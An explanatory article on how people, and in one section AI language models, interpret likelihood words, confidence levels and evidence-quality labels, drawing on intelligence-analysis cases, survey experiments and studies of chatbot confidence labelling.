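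In *Probability and confidence*, Duke (2023) tested whether better explanations would help readers understand likelihood and confidence terms. In the first two experiments, 275 and 796 people read judgments about three overseas military operations, estimated the probabilities, and said how strongly they supported approving or delaying each operation. Some saw only the terms, while others also saw numerical ranges, either in a table or in the text. The numbers helped people interpret the likelihood terms but not the confidence levels. People did not adjust the width of their estimates, or their decisions, to the confidence level as they should have.

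These results seem to contradict the experiment at the National War College, where officials responded sensibly to differences in confidence. The wording may explain why. Friedman and Zeckhauser described the basis for each judgment in full sentences and never asked officials to interpret "high" or "low" confidence. People can evidently use that information when it is spelled out, but they can't infer it from a single word.

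### Confidence levels in real decisions

When Michael Hayden briefed George W. Bush on the al-Kibar reactor in 2007, he expressed low confidence that the site belonged to a weapons program. Bush connected this rating with his requirement that a threat be imminent, though he does not seem to have taken it to mean "probably false". The rating described the strength of the evidence, not when a threat would arrive. The reactor was still years from producing material for a bomb, so the threat would not have been imminent even if the analysts had found all the evidence they were looking for. A president could reasonably require both strong evidence and an imminent threat, but he can't use a confidence level to judge whether a threat is imminent.

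The label may not have changed the outcome, because Bush did not need to act right away in any case. The account comes from a memoir that Hayden published nine years later, so Bush's exact reasoning is uncertain.

The "high confidence" in the 2002 estimate on Iraq caused the opposite problem. The Bush administration publicly justified the war as a way to stop Iraq from getting nuclear weapons. But the nuclear case relied on circumstantial evidence, which analysts interpreted in light of Saddam Hussein's past behaviour. State Department analysts disputed an important part of it, the claim that Iraq had bought aluminium tubes for centrifuges to enrich uranium.

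The published reports did not make clear how much the conclusion depended on what analysts already believed about Saddam, so a reader could take "high confidence" to mean that the evidence itself was strong. No one can know whether a clearer statement would have changed any decisions, since leaders may have had other reasons for going to war.

According to the National Intelligence University paper, the 2015 rule that analysts must state likelihood and confidence separately did not end confusion about the two. The National Intelligence Council hired a contractor to work out what confidence levels represent and how analysts should use them, and agencies were still issuing new or revised guidance in December 2018. This shows continuing disagreement inside the agencies, but it doesn't show whether readers understand likelihood and confidence better in two sentences than in one.

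### Translating words into numbers

Likelihood terms confuse readers even without confidence levels. In *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities*, Mandel and Irwin (2021) tested a NATO scale on which "likely" means 60% to 90% and "unlikely" means 10% to 40%. They showed the scale to 1,202 people from the United States and Canada, then gave them an analyst's forecast about 1,000 displaced civilians. The forecast expressed likelihood as a word, a word with its range, or the range alone. In one version, the analyst judged it "likely" that half of the civilians would survive.

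Participants then gave their best estimate of the probability the analyst had in mind. The first column of results covers those who had seen the full scale, with its numbers:

| Format of the forecast | Best estimates inside NATO's range | Estimates of 49% to 51% |
|---|---|---|
| Word | 40% | 37% |
| Word and range | 69% | 9% |
| Range | 69% | 6% |

People who saw a word with its range gave very different estimates from people who saw only the word, but similar estimates to people who saw only the range. With words alone, the typical estimate was close to 50% for both "likely" and "unlikely", largely because so many people answered "fifty-fifty". When Mandel and Irwin left those people out, the typical estimates fell inside NATO's ranges but were still less extreme than those from people who saw only ranges.

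The forecast may have encouraged some of these answers. It was about whether *half* of the civilians would survive or die, and for people who saw only a word, "half" was the only number in the sentence. A forecast about a single event might have produced fewer answers of 50%.

Numbers didn't completely solve the problem either. About three in ten people gave a best estimate outside the range still shown on their screen. People who did better on a test of basic numerical skills agreed more closely with the scale, but the correlations were weak, at about 0.2.

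If people read these words so differently, an AI model might use its own scale. In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) asked 19 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, to turn 11 words into numbers from 0 to 100. They compared the averages with a benchmark that combines 20 studies of people.

The models ranked the words in the same order as people did and gave similar values to most of them. The largest difference was for "possible", which averaged about 51 for models and 37 for people. Few individual readers are close to that human average, because some take "possible" to mean almost no chance and others about even odds.

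Petridis and colleagues also checked whether opposites add up to 100. For a word w and its opposite v, they calculated:

gap = average number for w + average number for v − 100

If "likely" meant 70 and "unlikely" meant 30, the gap would be 0. The actual gaps were mostly negative:

| Pair | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible and certain | −0.1 | −2 |
| Very unlikely and very likely | −4.3 | −7 |
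| Improbable and probable | −8.8 | −16 |
| Unlikely and likely | −4.3 | −15 |

A person who puts "likely" at 70% would typically put "unlikely" at about 15%, not 30%. Models came closer to giving such opposites numbers that add up to 100%, and they gave higher numbers than people to both positive and negative words. So when a model calls a side effect "unlikely", a patient may imagine a somewhat smaller risk than the number the model would give. The team found only weak evidence that negative words caused a larger mismatch than positive ones.

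The results cover what a word means on its own, not how a model uses it in its answers. A model could define "likely" as 70% when asked and still attach it to answers that are right half the time. In the benchmark tests by Liu and colleagues, the accuracy of answers given with the same phrase varied widely by subject. Petridis and colleagues cite an earlier finding by Belém and colleagues that models assign a higher number to the same word when they judge the statement it describes to be true. People do this too, but much less. The 11 words did not include "high", "medium" or "low", which don't correspond to any obvious number and may vary even more.

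### "Low" quality of evidence and no label at all

Most answers and headlines have no evidence rating, so it matters what people assume when they don't see one. In *The effects of quality of evidence communication on perception* (2021), Schneider, Freeman and colleagues at the University of Cambridge tested this with 2,140 Americans during the COVID-19 pandemic. They adapted a graphic from the medical journal *The Lancet* that gave the chance of infection or transmission as 16% without eye protection and 5.5% with it. The original graphic listed the certainty of this evidence as low.

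In the first experiment, 949 people saw the same percentages, with the evidence labelled either "high" or "low". Those who saw "low" trusted the information less, thought eye protection was less effective, and were less inclined to wear it. These answers did not depend on whether the label described the "quality" or the "certainty" of the evidence, the two terms GRADE has used, although people found "quality" slightly easier to understand.

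The second experiment added a group with no label. Its 1,191 participants answered on scales from 1 to 7:

| Question | Low | No label | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| How trustworthy is the information? | 4.07 | 4.48 | 4.68 |
| How effective is eye protection? | 4.11 | 4.45 | 4.65 |
| How likely are you to wear it? | 3.48 | 3.55 | 3.72 |

People who saw no label gave significantly higher ratings for trust and effectiveness than those who saw "low", but their ratings did not differ significantly from those of people who saw "high". Schneider and colleagues conclude that people treat unlabelled evidence as if it were high quality. That goes slightly too far, because the average ratings without a label are about two-thirds of the way from "low" to "high", and the experiment could have missed a small difference. The researchers also suggest that people may instead assume evidence is of middling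 quality and react more strongly to bad news about it than to good news.

On either explanation, leaving out a "low" label makes weak evidence look better than it is. A chatbot that shows a rating only when its confidence is high could mislead people in the same way, if they treat its unlabelled answers as they treated the unlabelled graphic.

The "low" label also made eye protection seem less effective, although the percentages stayed the same. Readers of intelligence reports similarly lower a probability when they see "low confidence". Expecting a smaller benefit can make sense if the evidence is weak because of bias, but not if the only problem is imprecision.

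The effects on intended behaviour were less consistent. People who saw "low" were less willing to wear eye protection in the first experiment, but the difference was not significant in the second. Neither experiment measured what people later did.

### Remedies that researchers have tested

The best-supported way to help readers understand a likelihood term is to print a numerical range beside it. Mandel and Irwin cite experiments by Budescu and colleagues on the climate panel's terms, across 24 countries and 17 languages, in which this worked better than a separate table of definitions. With a table, people have to look up or remember the meaning. In Mandel and Irwin's own experiment, only about half of those who could reopen the NATO scale did so. Opening it helped people who saw only a word, but they still did worse than those who saw a range in the sentence.

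Organisations could also choose ranges that match what readers already think the words mean. Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2015), in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, built scales from how people interpreted the words. Readers understood these better than the scales of the climate panel, the US National Intelligence Council and British defence intelligence. The same approach could help with AI labels, but a developer would still have to make sure that answers marked "high" are right as often as readers expect.

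Numbers have not worked as well for confidence levels. A table with different ranges for different levels of confidence didn't improve people's interpretation of confidence, although Duke had expected it to help by showing directly that low confidence means a less precise estimate. In a third experiment, with 510 people, explaining the source of the analyst's uncertainty brought participants' support for an operation more into line with the confidence level. So a short reason, such as "low, because the only source is an anonymous post", may be more useful than another definition of "low".

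Warren and colleagues cite an experiment by Bo, Wan and Anderson in which highlighting the doubtful parts of an AI answer made people less likely to accept wrong answers, but also more likely to reject right ones. Tests of labels therefore need to count both kinds of mistake, because a warning that makes people distrust everything can reduce the first only by increasing the second.

Sources let readers check a claim for themselves. In another experiment cited by Warren and colleagues, Kim and colleagues found that people who checked an AI's sources were better at deciding when to rely on its answers, though they still sometimes relied on it too much. But Warren's interviewees said they might not check sources when they were in a hurry. They liked short excerpts that showed exactly which text supported a claim.

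Warren and colleagues recommend that chatbots explain what a confidence rating means and how the system produced it, but they did not test such explanations in their experiment. The plain confidence label came with a "Learn more" link, which participants could not open because it was part of a static screenshot.
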